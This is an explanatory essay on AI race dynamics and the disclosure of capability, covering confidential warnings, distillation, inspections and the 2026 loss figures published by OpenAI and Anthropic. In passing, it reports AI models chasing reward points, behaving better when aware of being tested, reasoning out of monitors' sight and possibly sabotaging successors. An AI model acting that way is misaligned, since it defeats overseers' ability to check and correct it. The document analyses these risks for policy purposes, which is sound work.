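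Publicity now adds only 0.2 to an advanced developer's payoff, while pursuit would lower it by 2. If the rival pursued after more than 10% of public warnings, every advanced developer would report confidentially. The remaining public warnings would all come from less advanced developers, so the rival would stop pursuing. The rival therefore pursues after 10% of public warnings, down from 75%, even though it still sees a 40% chance that a developer who warns publicly is advanced.

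Developers also report more of their findings. Less advanced developers publish 40%, up from 27%. Advanced developers report 38%, up from 12%, and just over half of those reports are confidential. Accidents fall by about 91 per 10,000 findings, whereas the same reward without a confidential channel raised them by 14.

This large improvement depends on the reports staying confidential. News of dangerous models has often leaked from AI companies, and repairing widely used software involves many organisations, any of which could leak a report. A rival that learned of a report could draw the same conclusions from it as from a public warning. Even so, a developer could prefer to report confidentially if that were less likely than a public warning to provoke rivals into trying to catch up.

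### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

The best-known real warning of this kind came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. It published summaries of the model's benchmark results but sent details of unrepaired flaws privately to the people who could fix them.

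In the model, a rival has to guess at the developer's progress, but OpenAI could learn much about Anthropic's progress from the results published in the announcement. If a warning in the numerical example revealed progress directly, a rival would pursue an advanced developer after every warning. An advanced developer would then issue no warnings with a reward of 1.4, and would report only 2% of its findings with a reward of 2.1. Anthropic warned anyway, so it may have expected a larger benefit or less pursuit than the example assumes.

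Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the benefit might have been marketing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported his remark, which he made on the Core Memory podcast in an episode dated 21 April. The remark doesn't show that OpenAI thought the danger was imaginary, because a company has a commercial reason to play down a competitor's impressive new model, whatever its own researchers think.

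In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) makes a similar charge against the industry as a whole, arguing that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more.

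This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still attract customers. In Ding's model, publicity counts as an outside reward whether or not the developer sought it. If the Mythos announcement won Anthropic business, the company's willingness to make it is weaker evidence that the warning reduced overall risk. The warning may still have done so, because defenders learned of real flaws they could fix.

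Ding reports no evidence that the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme on 14 April, a week after the announcement. This looks like a response, but the programme had existed since February, and helping defenders is different from speeding up research. To tell whether OpenAI sped up its work to catch up, an investigator would have to compare what it did with the training and release plans it had made before 7 April.

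Deterrence seems an unlikely motive for the announcement because the two companies compete so closely. A lead discourages a rival only if it looks hard to close, and by September OpenAI's Astra could also find and exploit software flaws. If Anthropic's lead had been too large to close, the incentives in Ding's model would have reversed. News of progress would have discouraged the rival, and advanced developers would have been the most eager to publish their dangerous findings.

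Warnings that developers decide not to issue are harder to study than the one Anthropic gave. Ding proposes that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep a confidential log of every test result a developer must record. Comparing the log with published warnings would show how many dangerous findings developers withheld, and whether the most advanced developers withheld the most.

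## What else a rival learns, and how it can use it

When a developer shows how capable its models are, rivals may learn more than who is ahead. They may learn that a goal is within reach, or pick up clues about how the developer reached it. If they can send inspectors, they may also find out what to steal or attack. The case for openness therefore depends partly on whether a developer can show where it stands relative to rivals without revealing this other information.

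### Proof that something can be done

Knowing that a problem has a solution helps a scientist find it. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of a book first published in 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought this knowledge put a scientist "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He argued that the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that building one was possible. He expected that once everyone knew this, scientists almost anywhere could build one within a few years.

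Suppose a company could try five approaches to a new AI capability, each taking three months and costing $100 million. Success would be worth $900 million, but the company sees only a 30% chance that any of the five works. Trying them in turn would cost $440 million on average, for an expected return of $270 million, so it doesn't start. Then a rival demonstrates the capability, and the company concludes that one of its five approaches must work. The expected cost falls to $300 million and the expected return rises to $900 million. The company starts, and succeeds after nine months on average. If it also learned which approach the rival had used, it would need only three months and $100 million.

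Well before August 1945, Soviet physicists had evidence that an atomic bomb was feasible. Stalin had restarted nuclear research in September 1942, and spies kept the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, well informed about American progress. The physicist Klaus Fuchs reported that the United States planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945 and to use it against Japan if the test succeeded. Even so, Stalin and his closest colleagues did not understand how important the bomb would be, according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of research by the historian David Holloway.

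The bombing of Hiroshima changed their minds. Two weeks later, on 20 August, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a special committee to build a bomb, under the police chief Lavrentii Beria, and ordered him to gather more foreign intelligence about it. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Holloway (2004) writes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by Arkadii Kruglov, that the hurry of this pursuit damaged the environment and led to neglect of workers' health and safety.

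Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, but it also showed that the United States would use one, and it left the Soviet Union facing a rival with a monopoly. Spies also supplied an American design, which the first Soviet bomb roughly followed. The four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test therefore don't measure the value of the proof alone. The physicists already had good evidence that a bomb would work, so the clearest lesson is that the public demonstration persuaded the people who controlled the money.

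### Reasoning models after o1

A similar rush followed OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage" and partly so that it could monitor that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

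In October 2024, a university team published *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), its first attempt to reproduce o1. The team complained that OpenAI had revealed too little, and did not aim to match o1's performance. By late November, institutions and companies around the world were racing to reproduce o1, and several had claimed success, according to the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). DeepSeek's R1, which roughly matched o1, followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1.

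*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its model to reason. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and training made it more likely to give answers like those that scored above the group's average. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without any human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek researchers had described the training algorithm in early 2024, before o1 came out, so they didn't get it from OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement of o1 may instead have convinced DeepSeek that the approach deserved more computing power.

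The dates don't show that OpenAI's announcement led DeepSeek to build R1, because DeepSeek might have built it anyway. OpenAI also revealed its general approach along with the result, so any effect could have come from knowing the approach rather than from knowing that a reasoning model was possible.

### Clues to the method

A report on a model's capabilities can contain clues about the methods behind them. OpenAI published charts showing that o1 became more accurate with more training and with more time to think. The charts helped customers and rivals judge how good the model was, but rivals could also learn from them that using more computing power for training or thinking would improve accuracy.

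Selling access to a model gives away even more, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, which developers call *distillation*. Huang and colleagues prompted o1 to write out long solutions and trained an open model on tens of thousands of them. That model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, while o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released, solved 12. A difference of one problem means little, and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. Huang and colleagues note that the original model limits what a copy can learn from it, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for overtaking.

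They then trained another model on o1's mathematical solutions and checked how safely it answered other questions. Its score fell from 92% to 86.5% on one safety test, rose slightly on a second and stayed at 100% on a third. The average drop was small, but it suggests that a follower can copy a capability without the precautions that came with it.

Publishing an unreleased model's score gives rivals none of the model's answers to train on. The score could reveal more about the developer's current capabilities than releasing an older model would, while revealing less about its methods.

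In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness about science and source code to make an AI race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier.

Bostrom worried that a closer race would take away the leader's chance to be careful. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A leader with a year's advantage can do the work, but one with a month's advantage would lose the lead by doing it. The same applies to a precaution that makes an AI run much more slowly. And the more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

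Bostrom thought openness about capabilities, which doesn't require a developer to publish technical details, would have mixed effects. It could intensify a race, but it would also help society prepare and help governments see when to intervene. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, which could build trust, reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety and, in the terms of the race models, lower enmity. He also favoured sharing safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else.

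In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, risk depends far more on the size of the lead than on whether competitors know it, which helps show why Bostrom's distinction matters. A disclosure that mostly reveals a developer's position in the race may therefore do little harm in itself, but it may do a great deal of harm if it also lets the follower catch up.

Bostrom added that early openness does less harm, because ideas published long before the final stage of a race would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and become secretive later, but then its early openness would not be a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

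### Inspections that reveal too much

A government might ask to inspect a rival's AI rather than rely on the rival's word. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states usually refuse such requests. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections had no other effect, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

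Inspectors also see things other than what they came to check. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting problem the *transparency–security trade-off*. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides won't make a deal.

Their condition for deterring a secret weapons programme, leaving out the slight discount for waiting one round, is

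(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect it if it doesn't succeed. G is the value of the new weapon, k is the cost of the attempt, and S is the most the cheating state could lose if the deal collapsed. The state loses S even if the programme succeeds, because in the model nobody can hide a finished weapon.

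Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 20, k is 1 and S is 6. Cheating then has an expected gain of 3, so the state must face at least a 50% chance of losing the deal. τ must therefore be at least 37.5%. If inspections that detect more than 30% of attempts would also show the other side how to win a war, no deal can work.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but resisted the inspections that might have proved it. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to get past his guards.

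American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspections as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. They had some reason for suspicion, since Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Only permanent inspections could have reassured them, but these would have left Saddam exposed indefinitely.

Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in two other settings, the Cold War and the years between the world wars. Arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the problem is common, but not that it caused all of that spending.

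### Inspecting something that can be copied

States can avoid the trade-off if they can watch each other from outside, as the United States did with the satellites that ended fears of a missile gap. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit, because they are small and hard to tell apart from civilian technology. AI models pose the same problem, since a company can use the same model to serve customers and to look for security flaws.

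AI models are also easier to steal than most weapons. Someone with enough access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) can copy the whole model, whereas an inspector at a missile factory can't leave with a missile. A rival with the copy and enough computing power could match the leader's best system almost at once, although it might still not know how to train the next one.

The danger depends on what the developer wants to prove. To show how capable a model is, it can let an outsider run tests without handing over the weights. To show that it has no stronger model, or that it has stopped training one, it might have to open its data centres and training records, where rivals could find its methods and weights. Any agreement on restraint depends on proof that developers are holding back, which is unfortunately riskier for them to give than proof that they are ahead.

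A developer that refused inspectors because it feared theft could also find itself in Iraq's position, with its rivals concluding that it was hiding a dangerous model.

### Who secrecy keeps in the dark

Some advocates of openness, including Kokotajlo, reply that serious rivals will find out anyway. If they are right, secrecy mainly stops the public and regulators from learning what competitors already know.

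The history of the atomic bomb supports much of this. The American physicist Theodore Hall gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb while he worked on the Manhattan Project, which most Americans did not learn about until August 1945. The government's official account, the Smyth Report, came out on 12 August, according to the Nuclear Museum. Despite this intelligence, Stalin gave the bomb top priority only after the United States had used it. Even a rival with excellent spies may react more strongly to a public demonstration than to its spies' reports.

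Secrecy can also slow down the side that practises it. Wiener recalled that three American military projects had needed the same equation during the war. They couldn't share their work, so each had to solve it separately, which wasted between six months and a year, and probably more. He doubted that an enemy who stole the solution would have gained as much, because they could not have joined the informal discussions that made the work usable. By this reasoning, secrecy does more harm than it seems to, and a rival gains less from stolen information.

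The evidence from AI is more indirect. Bostrom considered the movement of staff and interns an important way for ideas to spread. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, even though companies such as OpenAI kept many of their methods private. Leaks could explain the small gap, but so could distillation or independent discovery.

The evidence is clearer that secrecy aimed at competitors also affects everyone else. When Anthropic cut evidence from METR's published study to avoid helping other developers, it also kept that evidence from the public, whether or not any competitor already had it.

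A developer could give the missing details to regulators in confidence, so regulators' need for information doesn't by itself justify telling rivals. But every official who receives the details is another person a rival could recruit.

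## The training figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, to each other and the public, training scores for models they had not released. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a training score for the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one unreleased model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with the same kind of score for Anthropic's models, three of them unreleased.

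Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

### What the score measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. In the second, reinforcement learning improves its reasoning and coding. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, so lower is better.

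Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A tester shows the model the start of a passage and records the probability, p, that it gave to the token that really came next. After repeating this for every token in the test text, the tester works out

loss = average of −ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 0.99, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and at 0.76 about 47%.

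GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposed that developers slow down together by adopting common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

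Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It sums up many abilities in one number, and it stays useful after models score near the maximum on ordinary tests. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an early warning of what the finished model might do.

### Seven times faster

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Their calculation excludes the unreleased model. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

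The unreleased model is ahead of Astra by about two months of progress at the new rate, or 16 months at the old one. If the new rate continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after its November model, so a common limit at that level would have to be ready by early 2027.

The curve may exaggerate the acceleration. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the published scores don't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change might have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later fall look steeper. But the change can't by itself explain a sudden fall in 2026.

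The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test set also consists of code, so OpenAI could have lowered the loss by training on more code, without its models improving as much at predicting other text.

Measures of finished models don't show the same acceleration. METR found no matching change in early 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in an index of its own. In a 5 December note, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use the long answers they write while working on a problem. A company can improve a model's skill at this, and its test results, while the model's loss hardly changes.

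A rival who looked only at OpenAI's loss would therefore have underestimated the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Loss barely differed between the two models, although OpenAI's models became far more capable in the almost three years separating them. The steep fall in loss in 2026 could then have convinced the rival that OpenAI was pulling away much faster than its test results showed.

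### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was "responding in kind". He reported that the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for the strongest model the company was using in-house in November 2026. He also published scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models.

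| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

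Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 are on different scales, so Anthropic's lower number doesn't show a better result. The companies used different test texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others. They also split text differently. Davidmanheim pointed out on LessWrong that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

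Suppose two companies' models predict a long word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one company splits the word into two tokens and the other splits it into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. A shared limit of 0.5 per token would stop the second company but not the first, although their models are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters would remove the difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment wasn't hard. Both companies would still have to test their models on the same text.

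The direction of each curve is easier to interpret than its height. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The first reason is that it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models are the clearest example of this.

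| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's version of the scale, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also gives o3 the highest score, at about 147, compared with about 137 for GPT-4.5 and about 128 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap.

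His second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while losing almost nothing. For example, it could end pretraining differently or train the model partly on a different goal. The finished model might be just as good, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a worse score on a test of finished models, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its own score, but thought loss was still harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

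Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what its developers want. As evidence that better pretraining helps, Kaplan compared four recent Claude models in an automated test for misaligned behaviour. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, with the weakest pretraining, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, with the strongest.

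Kaplan acknowledges that four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

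If Kaplan is right about how companies would respond, a limit on loss would slow the progress that rivals can now see but speed up progress that is hidden from them. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. They could then advance suddenly when the limit was lifted. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

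### What each company learned about the other

The exchange gave each company its first published estimate of the gap between the other's public and internal models. OpenAI's gap was about two months of progress, measured in loss at the 2026 rate of improvement. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, had almost the same loss as the company's unreleased August model and a capability score between those of its August and September models, so Anthropic's gap was two to three months.

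Two gaps of similar size nearly cancel out, so Anthropic's true lead may be close to its visible one. On Anthropic's scale, Fable 5.2 scored 3 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so 3 points is about a month of progress at that pace. Even this lead may be overstated, because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings available to the public.

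But OpenAI's gap in capability could be very different from its gap in loss. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss 0.029 below Astra's. GPT-4.5's loss was lower than GPT-4o's by almost the same amount, and it scored 10 points higher on capability. Another 10-point gain would put the unreleased model at about 186, level with Anthropic's best. Reinforcement learning could also have added many more points, as it did for o3, or fewer. Anthropic therefore can't tell from the published figures whether it is ahead of OpenAI, level with it or behind.

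OpenAI can better judge how the two companies compare, because it can test its unreleased model on public benchmarks and set the result against Anthropic's 186.3. Anthropic had no capability score for OpenAI's unreleased model when Kaplan published. Anthropic replied with more detail than it had received, so OpenAI learned much about where both companies stood while Anthropic's own information stayed incomplete. This put Anthropic in much the same position as a firm that announces a breakthrough in Kocourek's patent-race model.

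Some of what the figures revealed was already public. In a recent comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist pointed out that, by ordinary capability scores, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anyone could see from released models that Anthropic had caught up. The figures mainly added information about the models each company had not released.

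On the day of Kaplan's post, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much computing power the company uses to train its models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. Rivals who had estimated Anthropic's strength from its data centres now have reason to think its methods are unusually efficient. A smaller developer may also conclude that it could reach the frontier with the chips it already has.

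Neither company published its training methods or its plans. Raschka would have liked to see how much computing power went into each of OpenAI's models, which would help show how much of the improvement came from better methods. Lorica argues that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves at least as much attention as the models' performance.

### Calm or alarm

People who study AI risk mostly welcomed OpenAI's disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had called for companies to publish their best internal results, wrote, "Thank you for sharing this info. More than Anthropic did!" Ajeya Cotra of METR was very glad OpenAI had done it and hoped other companies would follow. Another METR employee, speaking personally, praised the amount of data OpenAI had been publishing, but wasn't sure that loss was the right measure for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for disclosing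 the figures even though doing so hurt its own interests.

Mowshowitz concluded from the figures that progress was speeding up and would probably keep doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki wrote that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. A steep curve that ends in an unreleased model may encourage the belief in a decisive lead that Emery-Xu and colleagues warned about.

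Praise from outside researchers is weak evidence of how competitors feel. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped AI companies could agree on common limits. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. Neither publicly treated the other company's figures as a reason to speed up, but a company that had decided to speed up probably wouldn't announce it.

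Other developers can learn from both curves how advanced OpenAI and Anthropic are without revealing anything about themselves. Each new disclosure therefore makes staying silent more rewarding, unless other companies press the silent ones to reciprocate. By the morning of 5 December in Beijing, 机器之心 had reported the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models in Chinese. Mowshowitz called on Google and every other frontier developer to publish their losses too, and at least one reader of Kaplan's post also wanted Google to do so.

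Two weeks is too short a time to tell whether the figures changed how carefully anyone develops AI. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a decision to cut or lengthen a safety test may never become public. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay eight days after OpenAI's post, which doesn't look like an attempt to catch up, but it may have decided on the delay before it saw the figures.

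OpenAI's disclosure clearly prompted only one response, Anthropic's own disclosure in December. In early November, Anthropic was still removing evidence from METR's study because it might help other developers. Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information, suspected that the full version of the study contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic's December disclosure contained the kind of information it had withheld a month earlier.

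## Ways to show progress without giving away methods

A developer that wants others to know how advanced its AI is must decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Regulators could use the information to protect people, but rivals can also read anything made public and could use it to race.

### Six ways to disclose

| Design | What a rival learns | What a developer could fake | Who would favour it |
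|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for everyone | Relative position, and perhaps clues to methods | Flattering tests, or silence about its best model | Critics of secrecy |
| Thresholds for everyone | Whether a developer has passed a certain level | A late or half-hearted test | Critics of secrecy, as a minimum |
| Delayed or pooled figures | An old or average level | The same as with exact scores, but with less chance of exposure | People wary of informing rivals |
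| Confidential reports to government | Nothing directly | Omissions that officials can't detect | People wary of informing rivals |
| Evaluators inside companies | Conclusions without most of the evidence | Projects hidden from the evaluators | Critics of secrecy, and some people wary of informing rivals |
| Checks on computing use | How much computing power goes into training | Undeclared chips or mislabelled work | Critics of secrecy who want restraint |

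People who think the effect depends on the gap between rivals don't prefer one method in every case. Their reasoning favours exact scores when rivals are far apart or luck could easily decide the race, and confidential reports when rivals are close and luck is unlikely to decide it.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to the first design in late 2026, although they used different tests. Customers can expose an exaggerated score once the model goes on sale, but outsiders can't tell when a company publishes the score of its second-best model and says nothing about its best.

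Saying only that progress is below a threshold hides how close it is. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate, which appeared only in a private version, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but a rival could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2.

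Thresholds also give a developer a reason to avoid finding that its model has crossed one, especially if crossing it brings new duties. The developer could postpone a test or put little effort into finding out what its model can do. According to Pulse Augur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged in 2025 that disclosure rules might similarly encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

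METR's first risk report combined its findings on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and came out in May, more than a month after that period ended. METR gave each company a private report and let it choose which of its non-public evidence could be published, but no company had editorial control. Readers learned roughly how advanced the four companies' internal models were, but not which company was ahead.

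Delaying publication makes the information less useful to a rival that wants to catch up, but it also lengthens the observation lag, which makes restraint harder to enforce. Pooling scores protects companies only if enough of them take part. If two companies publish an average score of 180, the one that scored 176 can work out that the other scored 184.

### Two companies that are nearly level

Armstrong and colleagues' race model can show how much the choice of design might matter. Suppose two companies race with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1/2. The leader's capability is 0.90 and its rival's is 0.85.

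If both developers publish exact scores, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, or 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. If both report only to a regulator that keeps the scores secret, each knows only its own capability, and the leader's safety is 0.90/1.5 = 0.60.

Now suppose that each company announces only whether its capability is above 0.50. Both are above it, so each knows that the other is somewhere between 0.50 and 1. The earlier formula for private information still works if capability is measured from the threshold instead of from zero:

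s = (c − threshold)/(1 + e)

The leader's safety is then 0.40/1.5, or about 0.27. The table compares these results with a race in which the rival's capability is only 0.55.

| What the companies report | Risk if the rival is at 0.85 | Risk if the rival is at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores to everyone | 90% | 30% |
| "Above 0.50" to everyone | 73% | 73% |
| Exact scores to a regulator only | 40% | 40% |

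Disclosing whether a company has passed the threshold makes both races more dangerous than confidential reporting does. A company that knows nothing about its rival can hope the rival is weak and so take more precautions. Once it hears that the rival has passed the threshold, it loses that hope, but the news doesn't show whether the leader has a comfortable lead.

The ranking depends on what each company believes when it hears nothing. In the table, each company considers every possibility equally likely. If the leader instead planned for the worst and treated its rival as exactly level, it would drop every precaution, and publishing exact scores would make both races safer. The ranking also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1/2, two companies that know they are exactly level still keep every precaution if decisiveness is at most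 4.

A regulator that has both scores could also require a safety level of 0.60 from each company, which would slow them equally and leave their order unchanged. Or it could publish the gap only when it is wide, to reassure the leader. That would work once or twice, but companies would soon realise that silence meant a close race.

### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators can examine exact scores, and much else, without publishing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks, and considered them the key to verifying any promise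 to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

In the past, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might also sabotage its successor before any outsider had tested either one. Evaluators also have to be inside the company if rivals are to trust its restraint, because testing a finished model can't show that its developer has postponed the next one.

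Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six employees had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

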